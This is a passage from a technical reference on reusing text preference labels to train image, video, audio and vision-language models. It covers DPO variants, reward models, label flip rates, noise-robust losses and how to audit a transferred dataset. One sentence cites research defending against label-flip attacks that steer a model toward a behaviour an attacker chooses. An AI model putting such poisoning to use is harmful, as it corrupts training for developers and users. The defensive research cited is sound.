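| Rewritten to match the text less well | 0.485 | 0.381 | 27.25 | 21.36 |
| Rewritten to be less attractive | 0.476 | 0.362 | 27.51 | 21.39 |

Random deletion worked best for matching the text, and the tailored rewrite worked best for appearance. A model therefore learns mainly, but not only, the quality that the alteration damages. Deleting words also improved predicted preferences, perhaps because shorter prompts produce plainer images.

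Ordinary DPO on the same image pairs raised the GenEval score to 0.484, achieving about three-quarters of DDSPO's gain. So the pairs were useful even when the finished images served as the training targets. Kim and colleagues also tested a version that generated no rejected images. They took an unrelated image generated from a full prompt, added noise, and used the degraded prompt only for the frozen copy's prediction. This version scored 0.489 on GenEval and 0.384 on T2I-CompBench, close to the full method.

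### A separate caption for each image

Saeidi and colleagues' method, DCPO, keeps both images in a preference pair but gives each its own caption. The human labels come from Pick-a-Pic, where people chose between two images made from the same prompt. Saeidi and colleagues argue that this prompt usually describes the preferred image better, so it works poorly for predicting the noise in the rejected image. In the captioning version, a model describes each image. In the perturbation version, the preferred image keeps the original prompt and the rejected image gets a paraphrase with some of the meaning changed. The hybrid version captions both images and then changes the rejected image's caption.

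| Training of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.30 | 55.8 | 0.478 |
| DPO with the original prompt | 20.36 | 56.4 | 0.486 |
| DPO with a caption of the preferred image | 20.40 | 56.6 | 0.496 |
| DCPO, captioning | 20.46 | 56.5 | 0.497 |
| DCPO, perturbation | 20.28 | 54.2 | 0.491 |
| DCPO, hybrid | 20.57 | 58.2 | 0.510 |

The third row shows that a more detailed caption accounts for about 40% of the hybrid's GenEval gain over ordinary DPO. Increasing the difference between the two captions raised the hybrid's GenEval score from 0.506 with weak changes to 0.510 with medium changes, but strong changes lowered it to 0.499.

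DCPO would be risky with labels made by construction. If the rejected image's caption correctly says "a blue cup left of a red plate", training makes the model less likely to generate that image from an accurate description. That can make sense when people rejected the image because it was ugly, but not when its only fault was showing the wrong colours for another prompt. The hybrid version partly avoids this by making the rejected image's caption less accurate, which may be one reason it did best.

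### Motion, timing and sound

A description of a video can also be wrong about what happens and when. Videos of "the cup slides off the plate and then breaks" and "the cup breaks and then slides off the plate" may share every object and even some frames, so a check on single frames, like OSPO's questions, could miss the alteration.

When researchers alter prompts for video, they often do so to steer a trained generator rather than to train one. *NoisEasier* (2026) has a language model write slightly wrong prompts, such as eight versions of a scene with a blue car in which only the colour changes, and uses them while generating the clip. *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* (2025) uses descriptions of physically impossible behaviour to guide the generator away from it. *CounterVid* (2026) generates videos from altered action captions, starting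 each from the same frame as the original, but uses them to train models that answer questions about videos. Xian and colleagues list text-to-video as future work for TDPO.

Preference labels for training video generators often come from sources other than altered descriptions. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-IPO*, use a reward model and alternate between improving it and improving the generator. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) reports that the best rejected clips came from adding noise to a video and having the model reconstruct it, which keeps the reconstruction similar to the original. These clips worked better than ones that shared only a first frame with the preferred clip. One comparison in the paper excluded clips generated from text alone because they differed too much from the preferred clips. Two videos generated separately from an original and an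 altered prompt would have the same problem.

In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied what people prefer in video clips with sound. In each of 9,146 pairs, the same model had generated both clips from the same prompt, and only the random starting noise differed. Annotators chose the better clip and gave their reasons from a list: match to the prompt, consistency between picture and sound, sound quality, picture quality, and completeness and coherence. When a pair is made by altering the prompt, the clips differ because of this random variation as well as the alteration.

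Individual automatic measures predicted people's choices poorly. On 1,150 test pairs, the match between text and picture agreed with people 54.7% of the time, and a measure of synchronisation 52.5%. Combining seven measures raised agreement to only 58.7%. A clip's match to its text, at least as CLIP measures it, is therefore a poor predictor of which of two clips made from the same prompt people will prefer. Because both clips in a pair shared a prompt, these results don't show that viewers care little about the description.

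In two trials of 200 pairs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model that compared whole clips, agreed with people on 80% of pairs with an obvious difference and 60% of hard pairs. Huang and colleagues had Gemini explain its choices on the labelled hard pairs. They kept 4,436 explanations, fewer than one for every two pairs, and discarded the rest because they had the wrong format or did not match the annotators' choices and reasons. They trained their own judge, VA-Judger, partly on the explanations they kept, and it agreed with people on 68.4% of the test pairs.

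They then used VA-Judger to train LTX-2, which generates video with sound. Twenty people made 4,000 choices among three versions of the generator. They chose the version trained with VA-Judger 62.3% of the time, a version trained on separate automatic measures 27.6%, and the original 10.1%. The VA-Judger version also had the worst synchronisation error, at 0.59, compared with 0.23 for the version trained on that measure and 0.43 for the original. Either the measure doesn't capture what viewers notice, or viewers forgive a small delay when the rest of the clip is good.

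A preference between two scripts depends on even more of these qualities. A reader may prefer a script for its joke, but a pause that comes half a second too late in the finished video may spoil it. No published study appears to test whether readers' preferences between scripts hold once the scripts are made into videos. *VPO* (2025) comes close. It trains a model to rewrite prompts for a video generator, using one set of preferences from a language model that judged the prompts as text and another from a reward model that scored the resulting videos. Generating videos from both prompts in each text-judged pair and asking viewers to choose between them would show how often the preference reverses.

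## Text preferences for models that look at images and video

A model that answers questions about a photograph or video still writes its answer as text, so a reader's preference for clear or complete answers could carry over unchanged. The difficulty is that someone who reads "the cup is red" can judge the writing from the text alone, but has to look at the picture to know whether the answer is right. In the notation of the first section, the responses are still text, but the prompt $x$ now includes an image.

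### A caption in place of the video

One solution is to describe the picture in words and have a language model judge the answers against the description. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, did this for video when models that could process frames were slow and expensive. They had GPT-4V write a detailed caption for each of 900,000 videos, using ten evenly spaced frames per video. ChatGPT then wrote questions and reference answers from a sample of the captions.

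The researchers' video model gave six answers to each of 20,000 of these questions. ChatGPT received the question, the reference answer, the caption and the model's answer, and scored the answer from 1 to 5. Answers that scored at least 3 became preferred responses, and the rest became rejected responses. This gave about 17,000 pairs for DPO. The scoring cost less than $20, whereas an earlier project had paid $3,000 for 10,000 human preferences.

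To check the scores, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V rate two answers for each of 490 videos, using the video frames. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's, and excluding ties, the two models preferred the same answer in just over 70% of pairs. This is well above chance, but more than a quarter of the labels could change when the judge has the frames. The check may also be too favourable, because GPT-4V had written the captions, so anything it misperceived could affect both sets of scores, and no person watched the videos.

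Training on the pairs raised average accuracy on three public sets of video questions from 62.7% to 70.8%. ChatGPT graded these answers too, and the gain ranged from 7.2 to 9.9 points depending on which version of ChatGPT was used. This is better evidence than the results on the researchers' own benchmark because the public questions did not come from the captions. On the researchers' benchmark, ChatGPT again used captions to score the answers.

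The method becomes unreliable when a caption leaves something out. Suppose a video shows a cook sliding an egg onto a plate and turning off the gas, but the caption mentions only the egg. When the question is what the cook does, answer A gives both actions and answer B gives only the first. A viewer would prefer A, but ChatGPT may treat turning off the gas as made up and prefer B. Training on many such labels would teach the model to leave out true details that a caption writer would skip. Ten frames also miss brief events, since in a one-minute video they are about six seconds apart. A judge that reads only transcripts misses tone of voice in the same way, but here the missing information can determine whether an answer is true.

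### Learning to judge from text first

More recent work keeps the pictures and uses text preferences to teach a model how to compare answers. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that writes out its reasons and then names the better response, A or B. In reinforcement learning, the model gets one point for following the required format and another for matching the preference label. Training starts from InternVL3.5-8B, a *vision-language model* (one that takes in pictures and text and writes text).

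The table lists the training steps. The last column gives accuracy when training leaves out that step, measured on VL-RewardBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers about images.

| Step | Training data | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 40,000 text preferences with written reasons, then 400,000 drawn from a set of about a million | 68.8 |
| Captions | About 19,000 preferences about images and videos, with captions in place of the pictures | 74.3 |
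| From captions to pictures | The model's own judgments of captioned examples, paired with the pictures | 73.4 |
| Pictures | About 20,000 preferences from the same sources, with the pictures | 72.6 |
| **All steps** | | **75.9** |

During the text step, the researchers froze the parts of the model that process images, because text gives those parts nothing to learn from. In the caption step, GPT-5 described each image or video, and the original label stayed the same. The label therefore existed before the caption, the reverse of the order Zhang and colleagues used. If the caption omits the detail that decided the preference, the model cannot learn the right reason for it. When the preference is between two generated images, captions replace both images and may omit differences in lighting or framing.

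To move from captions to pictures, the researchers first have the model judge each captioned example several times. They take the majority verdict and choose the most confident judgment that agrees with it. They then train the model to write both the caption and that judgment from the picture. This step needs no new preference labels.

The model trained with all steps was 9.3 points more accurate than a model trained only on the same image and video preferences, which scored 66.6%. Not all of this gain comes from text preferences, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning and did not write out reasons. Leaving out the text step lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, which is a better estimate of the value of text preferences, although this also removed the 40,000 examples with written reasons. Leaving out any other step lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

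The text step helped most on general requests, where the picture probably mattered least. It added 12.7 points there, compared with 4.8 on pairs that test for invented details and 4.0 on reasoning. On a second test, Multimodal RewardBench, the whole method raised accuracy from 84.3% to 96.4% on safety, but only from 87.3% to 88.6% on questions about what an image shows. This is what one would expect if text preferences mainly teach general standards, such as when to refuse and how fully to answer.

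MSRL's accuracy on a test of video answers also rose, from 80.6% to 85.5%. The test pairs and some of the training pairs come from Zhang and colleagues' dataset, which ChatGPT labelled after reading captions. The score therefore measures agreement with ChatGPT's labels and is weaker evidence of what viewers would choose.

### Merging two models without training

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, avoid both captions and further training by combining the weights of two existing models. One is Llama 3.2 Vision, which can process images, and the other is a reward model trained on text. Both descend from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so their language layers match. For these layers, one method of merging is:

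$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{vision}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{reward}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Each $\theta$ is a set of weights, and $\theta_{\text{base}}$ belongs to the common ancestor. The two brackets show how each model's weights changed from the ancestor's, and $\lambda$ controls how much of those changes to add. The merged model takes its image-processing parts from the vision model and its final scoring layer from the reward model. The version that did best on VL-RewardBench drops a random share of each difference before adding the rest.

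| Judge | VL-RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 |
| Vision model alone | 42.9 |
| Text reward model, without the picture | 38.9 |
| Text reward model, with a caption from the vision model | 43.8 |
| Simple average of the two models' weights | 51.0 |
| Best merged model | 59.7 |
| Best merged model, without the picture | 44.5 |

The merged model did far better than a judge that scored the answers against a caption, even though the vision model was given the question when it wrote the caption. The judge gets only the details chosen for the caption before scoring, while the merged model can use the picture as it scores each answer. The merged model's accuracy fell by 15 points without the picture, so the gain does not come from text alone.

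The benefit did not extend to every task. When the merged model picked the best of eight answers to the demanding questions in MMMU-Pro, 30.3% of its picks were correct with the picture and 32.1% without it, compared with 29.2% for random picks.

Merging also needs two models derived from the same base model, and Li, Lin and colleagues tested only Llama models. They used 400 labelled image preferences to choose settings such as $\lambda$, so the method still needs a few image labels. MSRL scored much higher on the same benchmark, at 75.9%, but it started from a different model, so comparing the two scores does not show how much the extra training helped.

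### When the text gives away the answer

A reward model can score well on preferences about images without using the images. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by training a reward model on each of three public datasets of such preferences and testing each model on all three. The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two datasets.

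They then removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy on the familiar dataset fell by only 1.2 points, so the text of the question and answers was nearly enough to predict the label. Models trained with images lost only 2.8 points when tested without them.

The POVID dataset shows how this can happen. Its rejected answers are good answers with errors inserted, and the insertions often describe things the question didn't ask about. A model could therefore learn to treat an answer with extra description as worse, even when the description is true. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on new POVID pairs but as little as 47.8% elsewhere. Length was another clue, but balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers lowered the text-only models' accuracy only slightly.

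To see whether these clues caused the failures on other datasets, Li, Wen and colleagues divided the pairs in each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model got them right. The ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. A gap this large suggests that the reward models depended heavily on the same clues, although some of it is expected because a pair that one model gets wrong is likely to be hard for another.

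The researchers' remedy trains a text-only model alongside the full one and gives each pair this weight in the full model's loss:

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ are the losses of the text-only model and the full model on the pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text-only model has a low loss of 0.1 on a pair and the full model has a loss of 0.3. The weight is then 0.25. If the text-only model has a high loss of 1.5 on another pair and the full model has a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.75. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the picture makes a difference. The developer discards the text-only model after training.

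Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also made the reward models better at choosing answers. On the MM-Vet test, a vision-language model scored 43.4 with a single answer, 39.9 when an ordinary reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset chose the best of 64 answers, and 44.5 when the reweighted version chose. However, reweighting cannot correct a wrong label, and the text-only model may also fail on a mislabelled pair.

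This objection could apply to MSRL and the merged model, since both rely heavily on text. The merged model performs much worse without pictures, which is some reassurance. Wang and colleagues do not report testing MSRL without pictures.

Another remedy is to build pairs in which the text offers fewer clues. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) took real image captions, changed one fact in each, such as the color of a fence, and labeled the real caption as the better response. The two versions have the same author and style and nearly the same length, so a model has to rely mainly on the image to tell which is right. They froze a vision-language model and trained only a small scoring layer on these pairs. The largest version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o.

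A scorer trained on pairs of human captions and a model's own captions of the same images got 36% on Multimodal RewardBench. This is worse than guessing, probably because the captions also differed in length and style. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues always preferred the reference answer to a video model's own, the model's accuracy fell about three points below its level before preference training.

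Even the one-fact edits did not remove every shortcut. On the safety pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, a small version of the scorer was right 99.8% of the time, while a larger version was right 18.7% of the time. Li, Fan and colleagues attribute these results to response length.

Their results also suggest caution about the benchmark gains of MSRL and merging, because a higher benchmark score does not guarantee better choices among a particular model's answers. They trained another scorer on a model's own successes and mistakes, as identified by automatic checks. It scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9% of their earlier small scorer. But using it to choose among a model's captions reduced the share that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points, while the earlier scorers brought no such improvement.

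### Text typeset as an image

The most literal way to turn a text preference into a visual one is to typeset both answers and show the model images of the pages. Typesetting preserves tables and headings, and a reader can still skim or look back. People would probably choose the same answer on a clean page as in plain text, but the studies below measure how accurately models answer questions from typeset pages, not how often people's preferences flip.

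Training can fail even when the preference label is still correct. Suppose answer A dates the American Declaration of Independence to 1776 and answer B dates it to 1716. People prefer A whether they read the answers as text or in an image. If the model misreads the small type in the image and takes both dates as 1776, training will reward some other difference between the answers. Larger type or a model that reads better might fix this, but new labels would not. If the type is so small that people give up on a long answer and choose a short one, the label has become wrong, and improving the model's reading will not correct it.

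*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they read text from an image. More than 30 models answered 1,500 questions, mostly multiple-choice, once as ordinary text and once as an image of the text. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a strong model for its size, answered 67.2% correctly from text and 64.1% from images, a gap of 3.1 points. The gap grew to 7.7 points with 9-point type and 9.2 with brush lettering, and nearly disappeared with larger type or standard fonts.

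General ability did not predict the size of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points and GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. NEO-9B-SFT lost 31, although it had done about as well as some of the other models on plain text.

Liu and colleagues tested how much of the loss came from misreading by having a separate program transcribe the images and giving the transcripts to the models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% from the original text, 52.3% from images and 56.0% from the best transcripts, which recovered more than half of the loss. Errors or lost layout in the transcripts are the more likely explanation for the remainder, since the model received the transcripts as ordinary text, but Liu and colleagues take it as evidence of a problem beyond text recognition.

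*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a cause other than misreading. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems from text but only 30.7% from images. Its average response shrank from 617 characters to 32 because it mostly gave an answer without any working. When the same model transcribed each image and then solved the transcript in a separate step, it got 94.8% right. The model could therefore read the problems, but it rarely worked through them when given only an image.

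Handwritten fonts also lowered accuracy, though two models the researchers checked could transcribe them with few errors, and those errors did not predict which answers were wrong. Sun and colleagues did not test reward models, but the finding matters for those like MSRL's, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. If typeset answers cut that reasoning short, the verdicts could get worse even when the model reads every word correctly.

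The loss may also be specific to artificial pages. GPT-5.2 answered 77.3% of questions about scientific papers correctly when given images of the real pages and 51.9% when given the text. Sun and colleagues suggest that models have trained on many documents of this kind.

To fix the problem, they collected the model's own correct solutions from text and trained it to produce them from images. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the mathematics images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, with the image-processing part frozen. Training on general-knowledge questions instead narrowed the gap between text and image accuracy on those questions from 7.4 points to 0.5. This was mainly because accuracy on plain text fell from 78.4% to 72.2%, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

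Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar repair with preference pairs in *Same Semantics, Different Paths*. They work with long documents, which take about 60% fewer tokens as page images than as text. The preferred response is the model's answer from the document's text, and the rejected one is its answer from the page images. Both are then used in DPO as answers to the image version. This labeling relies on the model doing better with text, and the researchers removed examples where its answer from text was wrong.

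Before training, changing the font, spacing and colours of the same text could lower the model's score on 1,000- to 4,000-token documents from 39.6 to 29.9. After DPO, such changes lowered the score by less than three points. On VTCBench, a test of long documents given as images, the overall score rose from 35.1 to 53.8, close to the original model's 55.6 with text.

Some of that gain probably came from training on examples that resembled the tasks in VTCBench. On that benchmark's reasoning questions, the trained model scored 44.2 from images, higher than the original model's 37.3 from text. On LongBench, a test with less familiar tasks, DPO raised the score only from 34.6 to 38.0, compared with 51.8 for text.

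## Checking a transferred label set before training on it

SpeechFeedback, the SWAG endings and the Moshi pairs were all used for training, but no flip rate was published for any of them. A developer can estimate the rate for a new dataset by having people judge a small sample of the rendered pairs. The procedure below uses speech as an example but works the same way for images and video. Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

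### The steps of an audit

The developer first sorts the pairs by the attribute that decided the text label. In the first section's weighted sum, this is the attribute with the largest contribution $w_k\Delta_k$ in the winner's favor, which was detail in the worked example. If the dataset has separate scores for truthfulness and helpfulness, as UltraFeedback does, the developer can use them for a similar sort. If it has only preference labels, a language model can read both answers and name the most likely reason for each label. The model will sometimes be wrong, but the sort only has to separate groups with different flip rates.

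It is also worth splitting the labels by the difference in length between the answers and by whether the prompt depends on an earlier turn. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, both were related to changes in preference between reading and listening. The developer should choose the groups before anyone listens, because with enough groupings to choose from, one will look safe by chance.

The developer then draws a random sample from each group and renders it exactly as for training, with the same voice, speed and filters. Repairing bad clips in the sample by hand would make the result too optimistic, unless the developer also plans to repair the whole dataset.

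People who have not read the text then play both answers in full, and half of them hear answer A first. They rate each answer on a scale and name a winner or a tie. The answer played second tends to gain a few points, so the ratings are worth the extra effort because a developer can subtract that gain from them, which isn't possible with only a choice of winner.

The flip rate of a group is the share of its pairs in which listeners prefer the response that the text label marked as worse. Ties aren't flips, but they need a separate count because training on them still teaches an arbitrary preference. The developer can then keep the groups with few flips, pay listeners to re-label the other groups that matter for the product, and drop the rest.

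### What random flips do to the signal

Suppose a listener prefers A to B with probability $p$, and the transferred label is the reverse of the native one with probability $e$, whichever answer is better. The probability that the dataset favours A is then

$$\tilde{p} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The preference keeps its direction as long as $e$ is below one half, but its distance from an even split is multiplied by $1-2e$. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the model that minimizes the DPO loss reproduces $\tilde{p}$ instead of $p$.

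Broukhim and colleagues found that text labels and listeners agreed on 65% of pairs for self-contained prompts, which makes $e$ 0.35 and the factor 0.30. Overall agreement was 53%, which makes the factor 0.06. If 80% of listeners prefer A, the training labels would favor A about 59% of the time with the first agreement rate and 52% with the second. A's Bradley-Terry lead would fall from 1.39 to 0.36 and 0.07, respectively.

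More data can make up for wrong labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that, for a simplified class of models, training with a fraction $e$ of the labels flipped takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as training on clean labels. This is about 11 times as many at 65% agreement and 280 times as many at 53%. By this estimate, a million transferred pairs with 53% agreement are as useful as about 3,600 clean ones.

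Experiments suggest that reward models can learn a good deal from weak labels if the errors are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% when 25% of the training labels were replaced with random ones. It fell to 75.7% with half the labels random, 72.2% with three-quarters, and 53.2% with all of them, which is close to guessing. Accuracy on safety judgments held up fairly well, at 74.3% with three-quarters of the labels random.

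A random label is right about half the time, so replacing a share $r$ of the labels with random ones leaves a signal of about $1-r$. An agreement of 65% therefore corresponds to 70% random labels, from which a reward model could still learn. An agreement of 53% corresponds to 94% random labels. The match is approximate because the experiment used graded labels instead of simple choices.

### Flips that follow a pattern

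The errors in a transferred dataset are unlikely to be random. Suppose readers decided 80% of the pairs on correctness and 20% on thoroughness, and listeners reverse every label in the second group because they find the longer answers tedious. The overall flip rate $e$ is only 20%, which leaves an average signal of $1 - 2e = 0.6$. But in the second group $e$ is 1 and the signal is −1, so the model learns at full strength that longer spoken answers are better. Adding more pairs of the same kind reinforces this error.

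*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared random label flips with flips that depended on length and made shorter answers look better. Its experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. The table shows how often the model ranked a clean test pair correctly. Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels.

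| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

With ordinary DPO, flipping 10% of the labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. Dr.DPO worked well with random flips, but did worse than guessing with 20% or more length-based flips. The DPO figures don't fall steadily as length-based flips increase, so differences of two or three points between rows may mean little.

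Deliberate label flips can affect a model even more. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, design defences against attackers who flip labels to steer a model towards a behaviour they choose. The flips in a transferred dataset are unintended, but they could also steer the model if people consistently judge responses differently when listening than when reading.

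### Losses that correct for noise

If the developer knows the flip rate, the training loss can allow for it. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ the loss with the label reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues' method, rDPO, minimises

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

This works because its average over correct labels, which have probability $1-e$, and flipped ones, which have probability $e$, equals the loss for clean labels. In that average, the terms for the wrong order cancel, and the coefficients of the terms for the right order add up to $[(1-e)^2 - e^2]/(1-2e)$, which is 1.

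The correction removes the bias but magnifies the noise in individual pairs. The weights on the two losses are 2.2 and −1.2 at $e = 0.35$, but 8.8 and −7.8 at $e = 0.47$, where the update depends on a small difference between two large terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, where the weights are much smaller in magnitude.

Tests of rDPO have had mixed results. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews using preference labels, 40% of which had been flipped at random. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 out of 1, while rDPO scored 0.99, as high as DPO on clean labels, but they had kept only pairs with a clear winner. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) flipped 30% of the labels in a general dataset at random and compared each trained model with one trained by DPO on the original labels. On a small set of test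 prompts, rDPO won 27% of the comparisons. The paper's own method, which adjusts during training how far it treats each label as correct, flipped or tied, won 62%.

A single flip rate is also a poor description of real data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair $i$ its own flip probability $e_i$ and minimise

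$$-\ln\big[(1-e_i)\,p_i + e_i\,(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the recorded preference. When $e_i$ is above one half, training pushes the model towards the opposite of the label. They flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback according to features such as length, and estimated each $e_i$ from length alone. The resulting model ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 47.7% for rDPO. The test suits their method, since length helped to determine the flips, but it shows how much a developer can gain by knowing which kinds of pair flip.

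These methods can't replace an audit, because they look for flipped labels without collecting any new judgments. *PLC-DPO* treats a label as suspect when it contradicts what the model has learned so far. In a transferred dataset, the readers' preference for long answers affects all the labels, so the model learns that preference and labels that follow it don't look suspect. Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge that their method can go wrong when the model and its reference copy share systematic errors, and they warn against using the method's weights as an audit of the data.

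Such signals are weak even when labels are flipped at random. Cho, Kim and Kim's method reduces the influence of pairs whose ranking a small change to the model could easily reverse. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the fifth of pairs with the least influence contained 30% flips, so a developer who dropped that fifth would lose more than two good labels for every bad one.

An audit can measure the flip rate for each group, and the developer can use that rate in either formula instead of a guess.

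### How much of the disagreement is rater noise

Two panels with identical tastes will still pick different winners on some pairs, because each panel is small. To estimate how often, suppose that readers and listeners would give the same ratings if the panels were unlimited, and that all ratings follow a normal distribution. For Broukhim and colleagues' panels, with reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.81, the two sets of average ratings would have a correlation of $\rho = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} \approx 0.77$. The chance that both panels favour the same answer is then

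$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi} \approx 0.78$$

Perfect transfer would therefore produce about 78% agreement, not 100%. Observed agreement was 53 out of 100, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 63%. By this calculation, the medium must have changed some of the preferences.

The calculation has a serious weakness, though, because these reliabilities describe single clips and not the difference between two answers to the same prompt.

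Agreement between random halves of one panel is a better guide because it measures how often the halves pick the same winner. On 30 prompts, it was 56% for listeners and 54% for readers. Running the formula backwards from these figures, and allowing for a full panel being twice the size of a half, gives reliabilities for the difference between two answers of only about 0.33 for listeners and 0.24 for readers. At those reliabilities, perfect transfer would produce about 59% agreement. The single-clip reliabilities for the same prompts would have predicted 68%.

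Since 59% lies inside the interval from 43% to 63%, the count of matching winners isn't enough to show that listening changed anyone's preference. Broukhim and colleagues' analysis of the rating gaps is stronger evidence that it did. The 59% is also very uncertain, because the interval for agreement between halves of the listening panel runs from 43% to 70%.

An audit needs a slightly different correction. Errors in the stored text label will reach training whatever their cause, so only the listeners' noise should come out of the estimate. Let $c$ be the probability that the panel's winner is the one an unlimited panel would choose. If the panel agrees with the text label on a share $a$ of pairs, and the two kinds of error are independent, the true agreement is

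$$t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - \frac{1}{2}}{2c-1}$$

Suppose the audit finds 65% agreement. If the listening panel has a reliability of 0.81, $c$ is about 0.85 and the true flip rate is 29%. If its reliability is 0.33, $c$ is about 0.70 and the true flip rate is 12%. A developer might re-label the group at 29% but keep it at 12%, so every audit should measure how well two halves of its own panel agree.

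### What it costs

For a 95% margin of error $m$ around an agreement rate $a$, the number of pairs needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

With $a = 0.65$ and $m = 0.05$, this comes to about 350 pairs. If nine people hear each pair and a trial takes 136 seconds, as it did for Broukhim and colleagues, the audit takes 119 hours of listening. At the $12 an hour they paid, that is about $1,430 before the recruitment site's fees. Seven of their 53 listeners failed the attention check, so a developer who pays everyone would need to budget about 15% more.

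These 350 pairs give one flip rate for the whole dataset. Dividing them among four groups gives each group's rate a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is small enough to tell a group with 10% flips from one with 50%.

Nine listeners per pair is the right number for getting a dependable label on each pair. If the developer wants only a group's flip rate, having listeners spend the same hours on 3,150 pairs, each heard once, would be at least as precise. Some pairs would still need several listeners so that the developer could measure the noise.

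AI raters can further reduce the number of human ratings needed. Broukhim and colleagues' rule allows fewer human raters when the AI scores differ by more than 9 points for speech or 23 for text. An audit could also use AI scores to choose which pairs people hear, for example by sampling more heavily from pairs where an AI rater that processes the recordings disagrees with the text label.

The developer then has to weight the results by each kind of pair's share of the label set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI rater agrees with the text label on 80% of pairs and disagrees on 20%, and that listeners reverse the label on 10% of the agreed pairs and 45% of the disputed ones. The true flip rate is 17%. If listeners hear 150 pairs of each kind and the developer pools the results without weighting them, the estimate will be about 27.5%. If they hear only disputed pairs, it will be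 about 45%.

AI raters that read text don't help with this check. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a checked set of 256 pairs, sampled by category, in which the researchers reversed a label when three language models all judged it wrong. This method can catch a mistake made by someone reading the text, but three models reading transcripts would tend to confirm a label that only listeners would reverse.

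### From ratings to a decision

Turning the ratings into labels requires a separate tie threshold for each medium. Raters' own choices can help a developer set each threshold by finding the rating difference that best separates declared ties from declared wins. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, when participants called a tie, their two ratings differed by an average of 3.9 points for speech and 3.3 for text, far less than when they named a winner.

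Readers and listeners still need separate thresholds after adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings. On 30 prompts, readers who named a winner rated the answers 1.40 of their own standard deviations apart, while listeners who did so rated them 1.11 apart. The gap for listeners was 1.33 with the expressive Chatterbox voice, so a change of voice may also require a new threshold.

Another option is to keep the proportion of listeners who chose each answer. The method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on such proportions, so if six of nine listeners chose A, the pair could enter training with a label of 0.67 instead of 1.

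The table shows how an audit of 100,000 pairs might turn out, with 88 pairs heard in each group. The numbers are invented and, for simplicity, don't account for ties or rater noise.

| What decided the text label | Pairs in dataset | Flip rate (95% interval) | Signal left ($1-2e$) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
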